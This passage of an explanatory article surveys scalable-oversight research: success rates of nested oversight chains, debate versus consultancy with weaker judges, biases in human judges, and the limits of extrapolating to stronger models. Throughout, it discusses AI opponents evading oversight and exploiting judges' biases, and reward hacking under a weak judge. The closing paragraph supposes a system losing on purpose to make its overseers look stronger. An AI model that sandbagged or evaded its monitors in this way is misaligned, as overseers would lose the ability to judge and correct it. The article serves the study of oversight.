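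| Steps | Each step, domain gap 0 | Whole chain, domain gap 0 | Each step, domain gap 400 | Whole chain, domain gap 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 32% | 3% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |

Two steps are more likely to succeed than one only if each step's success rate is above the square root of the single step's rate. With no domain gap, that threshold is 71%, and each step succeeds 76% of the time. With a domain gap of 400, the threshold is 30%, but each step succeeds only 24% of the time.

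The difference comes from D − G, the lead an opponent would have over an overseer of equal general ability. With no domain gap, D − G is −400, so an overseer beats an equal opponent 91% of the time, and smaller steps bring its chance of winning each contest closer to that figure. With a domain gap of 400, equals are evenly matched. Smaller steps can then raise the chance of winning each contest towards 50% but never past it, so the chance of winning every contest falls quickly as the chain gets longer.

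Even when the game favours overseers, extra steps eventually stop helping because each one is another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues show that in games that are very hard for the opponent, the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10)/400, where G is the gap in points. That is about two steps for a 400-point gap and nine for a 1,500-point gap.

One seemingly paradoxical finding is that oversight gets easier as the general gap grows if the domain gap stays the same. With a domain gap of zero and a general gap of 800 instead of 400, the best chain has five steps and succeeds 88% of the time. But the final system in this case is more intelligent than the original one and no better at evading oversight. Opponents near the first overseer's level are then even weaker, which makes the early steps easy.

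A more realistic comparison lets the final system improve at evasion too. Suppose overseers keep their 400-point advantage over their equals, but the final system is 1,000 general points above the first overseer, so the domain gap is 600. The best chain still has five steps, but it succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 58% for a general gap of 400. With equal slopes, the success rate keeps falling towards zero as the gap grows. If the overseer's slope is steeper, its advantage grows in later contests, so the success rate can stop falling.

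The researchers' online summary says that success in their games quickly falls to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, but in the paper, the curve for debate levels off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Neither success rate would be acceptable for a dangerous technology. Engels and colleagues point out that US regulators want the chance of core damage at a nuclear reactor to be below one in 10,000 per year. By the Elo formula, an overseer would need a 1,600-point lead to lose only one game in 10,000.

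Multiplying the chances assumes the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that links between steps could worsen or reduce errors.

A bigger assumption is that a model can be "trusted" as the next overseer once it has lost to its own overseer. Catching a model hiding a flaw in a program doesn't make it trustworthy. Developers would have to retrain it and check that the training worked, which the overseer might find much harder than spotting the flaw. The formula is best read as an estimate of how often a chain would detect problems, and it leaves out the work of fixing them.

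### Weak judges and stronger debaters

Debate might reduce the judge's need to keep pace with the debaters, because stronger debaters should also be better at exposing flaws in each other's arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this on questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but software marked which of their quotations were genuine.

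| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive, mostly by having each write several arguments and using the one another model rated most likely to persuade a judge. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because this helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. In consultancy, more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate. Selecting arguments this way requires only predictions of what will persuade a judge, not an answer key, so people could in principle use the same method on questions with no known answer.

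This was good evidence that debate can keep pace when the judge's only disadvantage is not having the story. Such a judge can still follow the arguments as well as the debaters can, but she may not be able to follow the reasoning of a system far more capable than she is. The genuine quotations also mattered a great deal, because without them a debater could invent a different story. The owner of the $100,000 could ask for quotations from a charity's accounts, but no quotation would settle whether the charity is the best choice.

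In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used judges that were less capable as well as less informed. Their nine tasks included mathematics, logic and questions about images, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the main debater. Debate again helped most judges when they couldn't see the source text. When judges and debaters had the same information, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, gained nothing from debate even when it couldn't see the source text, and debate made it do worse on questions that had no source text. This suggests that a judge must be fairly capable to benefit from debate.

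Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but only slightly, and mainly when the judge couldn't see the source text. Kenton and colleagues call this a weakly positive sign. Their more useful finding is that a lone AI adviser, allowed to choose which answer to defend, convinced the judge about equally often whether it had chosen correctly or not. When a second AI argued for the other answer, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, though it also rejected a few more correct ones.

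*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* returned to the same question in 2026 with far more capable models. One model answered programming or logic problems, a second copy of it criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings, including one with Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and Opus 4.5 as the judge, the judge's score (an average that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers) was about 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy. In the other two pairings, debate made no clear difference.

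The three successes were the most capable pairings, but the researchers found a more specific explanation. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two failures, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings can't establish a general rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a new model as a critic.

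This suggests how debate could keep pace as systems improve. The paper cites earlier research which found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but are also better critics. The judge's work will get easier if critics improve faster than answers become harder to criticise. The judge will fall behind if the reverse happens, even though each new critic is better than the last. The experiment doesn't show which will happen on the $100,000 question, because it used programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could check.

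Some formats may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges, but did worse than debate with stronger judges, by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, because the judges used with a second pair didn't differ enough in ability. The best method at a small capability gap may therefore not be the best at a larger one, so a developer might have to change methods as the gap grows. Such a method would be harder to call scalable in Ought's sense, because Ought wanted to swap in better models without redesigning anything.

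Oversight also has to keep pace within a single training run, since the model improves while it learns what the judge rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports on training with a deliberately weakened AI judge. The judge's verdicts worsened least when it read an argument, a critique and a reply, more without the reply, and most with only the argument. With the reply included, training on the weakened judge's verdicts produced a model nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no reply. The paper suggests that how quickly a judge gets worse during training may matter more than how good it is at the start. An extra speech made little difference in the programming and logic experiment, but that experiment did not train a model on the verdicts.

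Human judges, unlike AI judges, don't improve with each new model. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 94% of the remaining verdicts were correct. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that in debates designed to exploit common errors in human reasoning, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Experience of judging debates didn't make judges more accurate, and being familiar with the particular bias didn't help them resist it.

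More human time didn't help in Carro and colleagues' experiments either, when several judges discussed a debate after reading it. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. More human time doesn't automatically make up for a more persuasive system, and it can make people surer of a wrong answer.

### Systems stronger than any tested

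The models in the four games had Chatbot Arena scores between 1,103 and 1,377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The estimates for a 400-point gap therefore depend on extending straight lines beyond the data. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, which is far behind current systems.

Extending the lines also assumes that neither side reaches its upper plateau, although the theory predicts that both eventually will. If overseers stop improving first, oversight will get worse sooner than the lines show. If opponents stop improving first, because the task leaves them no more room for deception (as when an overseer checks a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors), oversight will work better than the lines show. The straight part of a curve doesn't show where that part will end, so anyone who predicts success against a much stronger system needs a separate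 argument about the task, like the proofs about debate.

The opponents, like those in Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' experiment, deceived only because researchers told them to, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to behave adversarially would be a more realistic test. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both used debaters that had been trained partly to be honest. That training may have made them worse at defending false answers, so part of the advantage of arguing for the true answer in these debates could disappear with a model that had learned to lie well.

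The overseers in the four games were models too, and improved along with their opponents. An unaided person would appear as a horizontal line on the same graph. Better tools give that line a slope, but the games included no people, so they don't measure how steep it would be. Real overseers may also lose sources of information. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, although OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall.

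The curves are still more useful than a general statement that oversight scales, because their predictions can be tested. Researchers could fit them to older models, predict how the newest overseer will do against the newest opponent, and then run the games. Gao and colleagues tested their formula for reward models in a similar way. If the predictions held for several generations, that would be decent evidence about the next one, provided the models were trying to win. A system that wanted more freedom might benefit from losing on purpose, and its low score would make its overseers look stronger than they were.
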